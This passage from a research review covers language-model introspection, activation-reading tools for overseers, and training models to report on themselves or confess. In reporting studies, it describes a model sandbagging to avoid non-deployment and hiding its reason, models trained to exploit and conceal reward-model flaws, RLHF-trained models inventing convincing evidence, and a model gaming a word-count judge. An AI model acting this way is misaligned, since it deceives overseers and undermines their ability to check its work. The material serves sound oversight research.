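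A model's answers can omit information that is present in its activations. Ferrara took more than 78,000 measurements across eight open-weight models and found that their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5007). In two of the models, a simple classifier that read the activations detected the alteration 75% and 96% of the time, which is one reason to build tools that read activations directly. Qwen2.5-7B never changed its yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when Ferrara had altered its computation (an AUC of 0.65). These results don't contradict the findings on larger models, because the models Ferrara tested had at most 15 billion parameters and Ferrara also altered them in ways other than injecting concepts.

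Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models for the review *LLM Introspection*. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection. Shiller adds that researchers with special access to the leading models now have to show that those models are different. Outside researchers can't settle this, because they can't inject concepts into Claude. Lindsey's result is still hard to explain as a bias towards answering yes, but Lindsey did not include Singh and colleagues' test with manipulated prompts.

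### Reports of feelings and experience

In some of Lindsey's trials, including ones with patterns for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 claimed to have an emotional response. The experiment could confirm that the pattern was present, but not that the model felt anything. Researchers would need cases where a model is known to feel sad and cases where it is known not to in order to calculate a likelihood ratio for "I feel sad", and there are no agreed cases of either kind.

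False reports of experience are easy to produce. At one layer and strength, Lederman and Mahowald's injections led Qwen3-235B to report a feeling of having hands 29% of the time when asked, and to say yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The model reported real injections more often than either of these, but the results show that a disturbed model will agree to some strange claims, including claims about itself.

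Some people think controlled tests could still make such reports slightly useful as evidence. Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, describes persuading a model that it can't feel emotion, then injecting an emotion pattern while it processes a text on something like how a doorknob latch works. Kalfus then stops the injection, asks the model whether it felt anything, and compares its answer with those given after a control pattern or no injection. If the model reported emotion only after an emotion pattern, despite having agreed that it couldn't feel any, the report would be hard to dismiss as a stock phrase. Kalfus thinks such a test may reveal internal effects of emotion patterns, but denies that it is evidence for or against consciousness.

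Whether a model's introspection could count as evidence of consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald note that on one theory, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, but they take no position on whether their findings qualify. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that theorists disagree even about introspection in people, with some connecting it closely to consciousness and others considering it an elaborate illusion.

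Other philosophers don't count these reports as evidence. They argue that a model bases its self-descriptions on public text that would equally support claims about another system, and that it has no lasting self for the reports to describe. Concept injection experiments partly counter the first argument, because the planted pattern appears nowhere in the text the model reads. But they counter it only for reports that a pattern is present, not for reports that the model feels something.

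Macar and colleagues fine-tuned models to affirm having thoughts and inner states instead of denying them. If developers can change the answer this way, "I have no feelings" is no better evidence than "I feel sad", and overseers shouldn't treat the denial as the safer answer.

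## Tools that put a model's internal activity into words

In two of the models Ferrara tested, a simple classifier found evidence in the activations that was missing from the models' own answers. An overseer with access to the activations therefore doesn't have to rely on a model's account of what is happening inside it. But a classifier detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and an overseer investigating strange behaviour may not know what to look for. A more flexible tool is an activation reader, a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activations in words.

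The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that overseers may catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

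In the supplier case, an overseer could record the model's activations just before it switched to B and have a reader describe them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give two reasons to prefer this to asking the model afterwards. A model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and it may also be dishonest. A reader that receives a single activation has less material from which to invent a story. But the reader is also a language model, and its descriptions can be as vague as a model's self-reports.

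### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about a model's activations. The overseer first runs the target model (the one under examination) on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then receives its own prompt, which contains a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and a row of placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the software adds one recorded activation to the oracle's own:

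$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, *v* is the target model's activation, and the double bars stand for length. The rescaling gives the added activation the same length as the one already there. Researchers inject concepts in much the same way, but here the oracle's task is to describe the added activation.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In about 60% of the examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. These examples are easy to produce in bulk, but they also teach the oracle to recover nearby text.

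Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. They could not have copied the word from the text, because it never appeared there. The researchers caution that the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when their confidence is low.

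### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers have these for only a few of the things an activation might represent. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The first, the describer, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, must rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

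Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, *h* is the original activation, *z* is the describer's text and *R(z)* is what the reconstructor builds from it. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained:

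$$\text{share of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

The denominator is the loss from guessing the average activation, $\bar h$, every time. A share of 0 means using the text was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.50 and using the text gave 0.15, the share would be 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

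This measure should penalise uninformative text. If the describer produced the same sentence for every activation, the reconstructor would receive the same input each time and could do no better than output the average activation. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is a single number and that four values are equally common: 1 and 3, from texts about purchasing, and 7 and 9, from texts about sport.

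| What the describer writes | The reconstructor's best guesses | Loss | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence for all four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the topic | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A different true statement for each | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A different false statement for each | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 0 | 1.00 |

The method's main attraction for an overseer is that a statement that fits everything scores nothing (first row). But when topics account for most of the variation, naming the topic can be enough to get most of the score (second row). The weakness in the last row is more serious. The loss does not compare the text with the facts, so false statements work as well as true ones if the describer uses them consistently.

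Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't require the text to be faithful or even readable. To make it readable, they first had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each of many passages, and trained both parts of the autoencoder on those guesses. They also checked whether the describer's exact wording contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the meaning of the sentences, though the sentences could still be false.

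### Vague answers and invented details

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. They asked the oracle 77 questions about a Qwen3 model's reasoning, using activations from 33 of the model's attempts to solve problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. In a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, for example, the model was working through what each of three people had said, but the oracle gave only the gist of the problem.

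When the researchers pressed the oracle for specifics, its answers were often fabricated. They gave the model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict the answers before the model had written anything. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. These precise-looking answers are no more informative than Qwen3-235B's repeated guesses of "apple".

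Another of their tests kept the words the same and changed the situation behind them. Some prompts gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while others gave only its area, which left out information the model needed. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's responses to both versions. They then tested whether the oracle could distinguish the two situations from the activations at each phrase. It gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the prompt was complete. Its warnings were therefore about as likely when nothing was missing as when something was, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

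Much of what autoencoders write is false, though it is rarely as uninformative as "the model is solving a problem". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean history. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether the text supported them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
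|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation from the text | 24% |

The reader is most reliable when its claims are vague. In the supplier case, "This is a purchasing decision" would probably be right, but it would be right whether or not the user's preference had swayed the model. "The model is deferring to the user's preference for B" would answer the overseer's question, but claims that specific are usually wrong. Developers who score readers only on accuracy will therefore favour vague ones, and scoring only on specificity will lead them to favour readers that produce false details.

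A claim that is usually wrong can still be useful. Suppose a theme is present in 40% of the texts an overseer examines and a detail in 1%, and that the reader's claims about each are right as often as in the table. A claim that the theme is present then raises its probability from 40% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A claim that the detail is present raises its probability from 1% to 24%, a ratio of about 31. The claim about the detail is much more informative, but it is only a lead, because an overseer who acted on it without checking would be wrong about three times in four.

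Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving a specific claim more weight if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring activations. They found that true claims recurred more often than false ones. But broad claims may also recur more often than narrow ones, in which case this rule would partly favour vague claims. The accuracy figures also cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Overseers care about claims about what the model was thinking, and nobody can check those in the same way.

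### Answers that did not need the activations

Even a correct and specific answer may reveal nothing new about the target model. The reader may have recovered the input text from the activations and answered from that text, which researchers call text inversion. An overseer who already has the text could answer from it without a reader.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two kinds of activation reader with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the question and input text but no activations. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

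| Model | Reader trained to answer questions | Untrained reader | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither reader did better on average than the model that saw only the text. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model given the rebuilt text matched the trained reader on most of the question sets. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a reader can report anything beyond the input.

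A reader model can also answer from its own knowledge. To separate this from the target model's knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of made-up people, which included details such as their favourite foods and sports. The two readers had never seen these biographies, and both scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the reader knew about the people and the target model did not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but the trained reader gave the answer in the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

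An overseer who uses such a tool in an audit could mistake the tool's own knowledge for the model's. Jakkli and colleagues found this problem when they used one, called an oracle, to study Qwen models that avoid topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed information that the models were withholding, but it sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations at all. It had started as a copy of Qwen, and its training seemed to have weakened the censorship.

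Recovered text also accounts for much of the oracle's apparent success at explaining why a model changes its mind. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle for the reason in about 2,300 cases where a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. Around 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and the figure fell to about 5% after they excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They also edited the model's reasoning to test whether the oracle's explanation would change. In one case, the model was using algebra to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and they edited the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation correctly changed to mention digits, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the activations it was reading. Every correct update in this experiment repeated a nearby keyword.

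Despite the results of these controls, readers can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. The oracles found some of the secret words even though the text didn't contain them. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their own version of the biography test, in which the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for open-weight models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained readers, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So oracles do pick up some information from the target model's training, but an overseer can't tell whether any single answer came from there.

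### False descriptions that pass the reconstruction test

Autoencoders need a different control because they are scored on rebuilding activations, not on answering questions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that changed the guesses from which an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B first learned to write. In one version, every guess ended with the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The describer learned to copy the sentence, but training for reconstruction eliminated it within 100 steps. This training penalized the empty text, as intended, because a sentence that never varies takes up limited space without helping to rebuild anything.

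In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false guesses. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for one trained normally. Yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible, which in this experiment meant that they were not true of the text. The normal autoencoder was not much better, with about 92% of its claims implausible.

Both autoencoders could score well partly because they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which greatly improves reconstruction. An autoencoder trained to write only about the end of the passage explained 67% of the variance. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small and fairly old model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more accurate claims but explained only 61% of the variance. This is further evidence that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder's claims are true.

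Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes reconstruction that depended on the wording of a false claim. Like the highlighted comma in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, such text is informative to someone who knows what it signals. The reconstructor has learned what the false sentences stand for, but an overseer takes them literally.

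Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, measuring separately how informative and how true their descriptions were. One language model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or sentiment, using only the description. Another compared each claim in the description with the source text.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims the source did not support |
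|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in a single sentence. All three are wrong, but the last two sound somewhat like "Grizzell", which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

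Vague descriptions could score well on the questions about topic and sentiment, so Lek and colleagues added a swap test. They paired each text with a very similar one with a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probable the right answer became with a text's own description than with the other text's. A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero, because it fits both texts. When the researchers retrained autoencoders on three open models, the descriptions became more specific. At the start of training, a text's own description made the right answer roughly two to three times as probable as the other description did, and this soon rose to between three and 11 times.

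The share of unsupported claims also rose as reconstruction improved. It had stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's own autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or on training details. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward an informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south halves the possibilities, but east and west cancel out when averaged, so the reconstructor's expected loss is no lower than before. To fix this, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text. If the copy shows that the activation points either north or east, a description that rules out north lowers the expected loss. Autoencoders trained this way remained about as informative, but unsupported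 claims increased less during training.

### Making oracles less vague

Part of the oracles' vagueness may come from the questions used to train them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that many of the original questions could not be answered from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess or give general answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

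Bauer and colleagues also used activations from several layers, trained the oracle on text the target model had written, and made the added activations stronger. To measure the results, they built AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles that includes one for vagueness. On a scale where 0 is chance level, the specificity of the answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracle was clearly less vague, but the starting level was very low and it is still far from dependable. Language models judged the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that these judgments are noisy.

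The trade-off between safe and specific claims appeared here too. The new questions at first made the oracle hallucinate more. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle making more claims that could be wrong. The later changes reduced hallucination, so developers can make an oracle both more specific and less prone to hallucination, though perhaps not with the same change.

Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests were unfair to oracles. In one test, which resembles the supplier case, the oracle had to detect when a model had changed its answer to suit a user's preference without mentioning the user in its chain of thought. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the user had swayed the model, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83. An overseer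 who read only its "No" answers would have missed this. The argument doesn't fully explain the poor result that Jakkli and colleagues reported on a similar test, because their result was already an AUC (0.60), although it came from only 20 prompts.

An overseer can also ask an oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if it comes up often enough. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of single answers were right. When they took ten answers and required at least eight to match, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. For 1,000 questions, that is about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong from single answers.

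In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared agreement across an oracle's answers with other signs that an answer might be right. They tested four oracles on the same task, with 6,000 samples for each method. The AUCs in the table measure how well agreement across 20 answers and the oracle's numerical confidence rating each separated right answers from wrong ones.

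| Target model | Right in free text | Right when choosing from 20 words | AUC of agreement | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle it was almost always 100%, and for the Qwen3.6-27B oracle it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

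The difference between the first two columns helps to explain why oracles are vague. In almost all its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 possible words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. When Torrielli and colleagues made it choose from the list in those same cases, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time. The oracle had evidence about the word, but it gave generic words so much probability that the evidence didn't show in its answer. A multiple-choice question removes the generic words, but an overseer looking for an unknown flaw can't list the possible answers in advance.

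Agreement works for secret words because the right answer is specific and differs from one model to the next. On an open question, an oracle can repeat a generic answer about any model. Agreement can then prove as little as it did when people asked DeepSeek for the same fortune several times, or when the oracle kept predicting 10 and 12.

### Using the descriptions as leads

Autoencoders have been most useful to auditors who treated their descriptions as leads. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left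 in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which confirmed the cause.

Editing a description can also show whether it refers to something that affects the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was planning to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence than a plausible description alone.

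The same researchers used autoencoders to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so they checked whether the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned it more often when it was more likely to be present. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Flags also tended to be less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

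A claim that appeared regardless of the circumstances would have failed these comparisons, but they don't show how strong the suspicion was. The method can also miss suspicion. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled points covered only a small part of each long response.

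In a more controlled trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal this. Agents with an autoencoder could discover the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviours without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. They were better at connecting these behaviours to a common cause, though they did not find significantly more of them.

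The autoencoder in that trial started as a copy of the suspect model, so it may have drawn on information stored in its own weights about the flaws. That is less of a problem than in Li and colleagues' experiments, because an auditor looking for information stored in the model can get it from a copy. It would matter if the auditor needed to find out what was happening inside the model when it gave a particular answer.

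Autoencoders also take too much computation to describe everything a model does. Each description runs to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

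## Experiments in training models to report on themselves

Developers can use activation readers to look for evidence outside the model's own account, or they could try training the model to give a better account. Whether such training can work depends on why self-reports are so often vague. Models may be unable to do better, or their training may never have required it.

### What ordinary training rewards

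A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, almost all of it written by people or about other systems. Developers then fine-tune it to give answers that people prefer. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither stage rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If the purchasing model says that buyers rarely sway it, nobody checks that claim against its record before reinforcing it.

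In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between outputs that are correct, outputs that a busy person approves of, and outputs that the reward model scores highly. Training optimises only for the last of these. The gap between being correct and scoring highly is especially wide for self-reports, because raters can seldom check them.

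### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of this pressure on two models that are now old and small. One, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

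| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly more correct. In the first row, people choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

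Rewarding approval did not make the arguments vaguer. The passage model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical before training, while afterward it produced convincing statistics and stopped contradicting itself. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is slightly less direct than the other two, because the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment.

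A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), did find more vagueness. It studied Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant before and after training for user satisfaction. The assistant had information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
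|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim that the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. This made a specific claim like "It supports 5G" almost as uninformative as a vague one like "I weighed several factors". Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it.

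More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating. Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% and weasel words, such as "studies suggest", by 26.8%, but after training neither had a significant effect on how well customers chose. True but misleading statements did the most harm, and the estimated harm per statement nearly doubled. The counts are rough because a language model classified the statements, and people doing the same task agreed poorly with one another. The replies were also about products, not about the model. Still, the results show that training can make a model's statements less informative without removing the information behind them, so other training might bring it out.

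### Predicting one answer at a time

The most direct remedy is to reward a model's self-reports for matching its behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this with short answers in *Looking Inward*. For example, they might give a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and record that it continued with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, they would ask the model what the second letter of its response would be if it received those words. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answer, "u". Because they asked for a letter, the model could not succeed by simply continuing the sentence.

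After 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether it was using information other models lacked, the researchers trained other models on the same records. Llama 3.1 70B predicted GPT-4o with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. Giving GPT-4o more of Llama's records did not close the gap.

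The trained models' predictions also reflected their less likely answers, even though each training example gave only the most likely one. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecast would be a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a test of this kind, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training a different model on those answers reduced the error only to 21.3.

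*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that one model may predict itself better than another does because the two differ in their training data or built-in biases. Llama's own habits, for example, might interfere when it tries to predict GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment on the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. They changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without any further questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had therefore partly shifted with its behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

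Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked about its response works out internally what it would write and then extracts the property it was asked about. That would explain why their method failed for long responses. Models trained to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

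The method also gave Llama no advantage over another model on a question that matters more to overseers: whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time.

### Explaining what changed an answer

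In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the causes of their answers rather than forecast them. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and trained a model to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. In another, they took a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of the model's activations with those for a sentence about Rome, and trained the model to say how its answer would change. They obtained the correct explanations by making each change and checking the model's answer. The table shows how often each model's explanation of Qwen3-8B was fully correct.

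| Model giving the explanation | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the model's answer about half the time, but before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Models similarly often fail to mention hints in their chains of thought. After training, the model's predictions depended on whether removing the hint actually changed its answer.

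These results seem to conflict with those of Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who found no self-advantage when they trained the same two models on edits to prompts. The range of edits may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' hints always had the same form and affected a one-letter answer, which a model might work out internally, as Binder and colleagues propose. The result is encouraging for an overseer who wants to know about that kind of hint, but it is little evidence of whether a model could report the influence of a buyer's passing remark that supplier B has been pleasant to deal with.

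The self-advantage may also come from a model's similarity to the one it describes, rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what Llama 3.1 8B's activations represented. On ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B itself scored about 50 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 49. Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger but has less similar activations, scored at most 34, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.

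### Training models to confess

A model can also report on what it has just done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it cheated.

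The reward model can't determine for certain what happened, so the model being trained could in principle deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should still favour honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the checker. Cheating is then the better strategy. In the confession, a lie might again succeed 50% of the time, but an admission that points to the offending line of code is easy to write and verify. If the admission succeeds more than 50% of the time, training will favour it.

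In one experiment that supports this argument, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI also tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. To interpret that figure, an overseer needs to know how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in half of all cases, it would have concealed or missed about 9% of its violations, compared with 22% if it did so in a fifth of cases. A model that always confessed would score 0%, so the overseer also needs to know how often the model confesses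 when it has done nothing wrong.

Barak and colleagues describe how a model's confessions changed in a later training run. When the model had behaved well, its confessions mostly said so or did not mention misbehaviour, both before and after training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. Training turned some vague answers into specific admissions, apparently without causing many false ones.

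It is less clear whether the model became more honest. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave also don't necessarily tempt it to lie about the misbehavior afterwards. The trained model may simply have checked its work more thoroughly, which would still help an overseer but wouldn't show how a model reports on itself when it has a reason to hide something.

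It is also unclear whether confessions depend on self-knowledge. Anyone could have written the confession about sentence lengths by counting the words. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can draw on the activations behind its answer, but they had not yet compared its confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's, which would be a form of swap test.

The confessions were weakest at explaining the model's reasons. In one test, the model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. After training, it did worse on this test. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say explicitly that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. Similarly, on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, an AI monitor often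 did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report, so it may miss problems that nobody anticipated.

### The moving target

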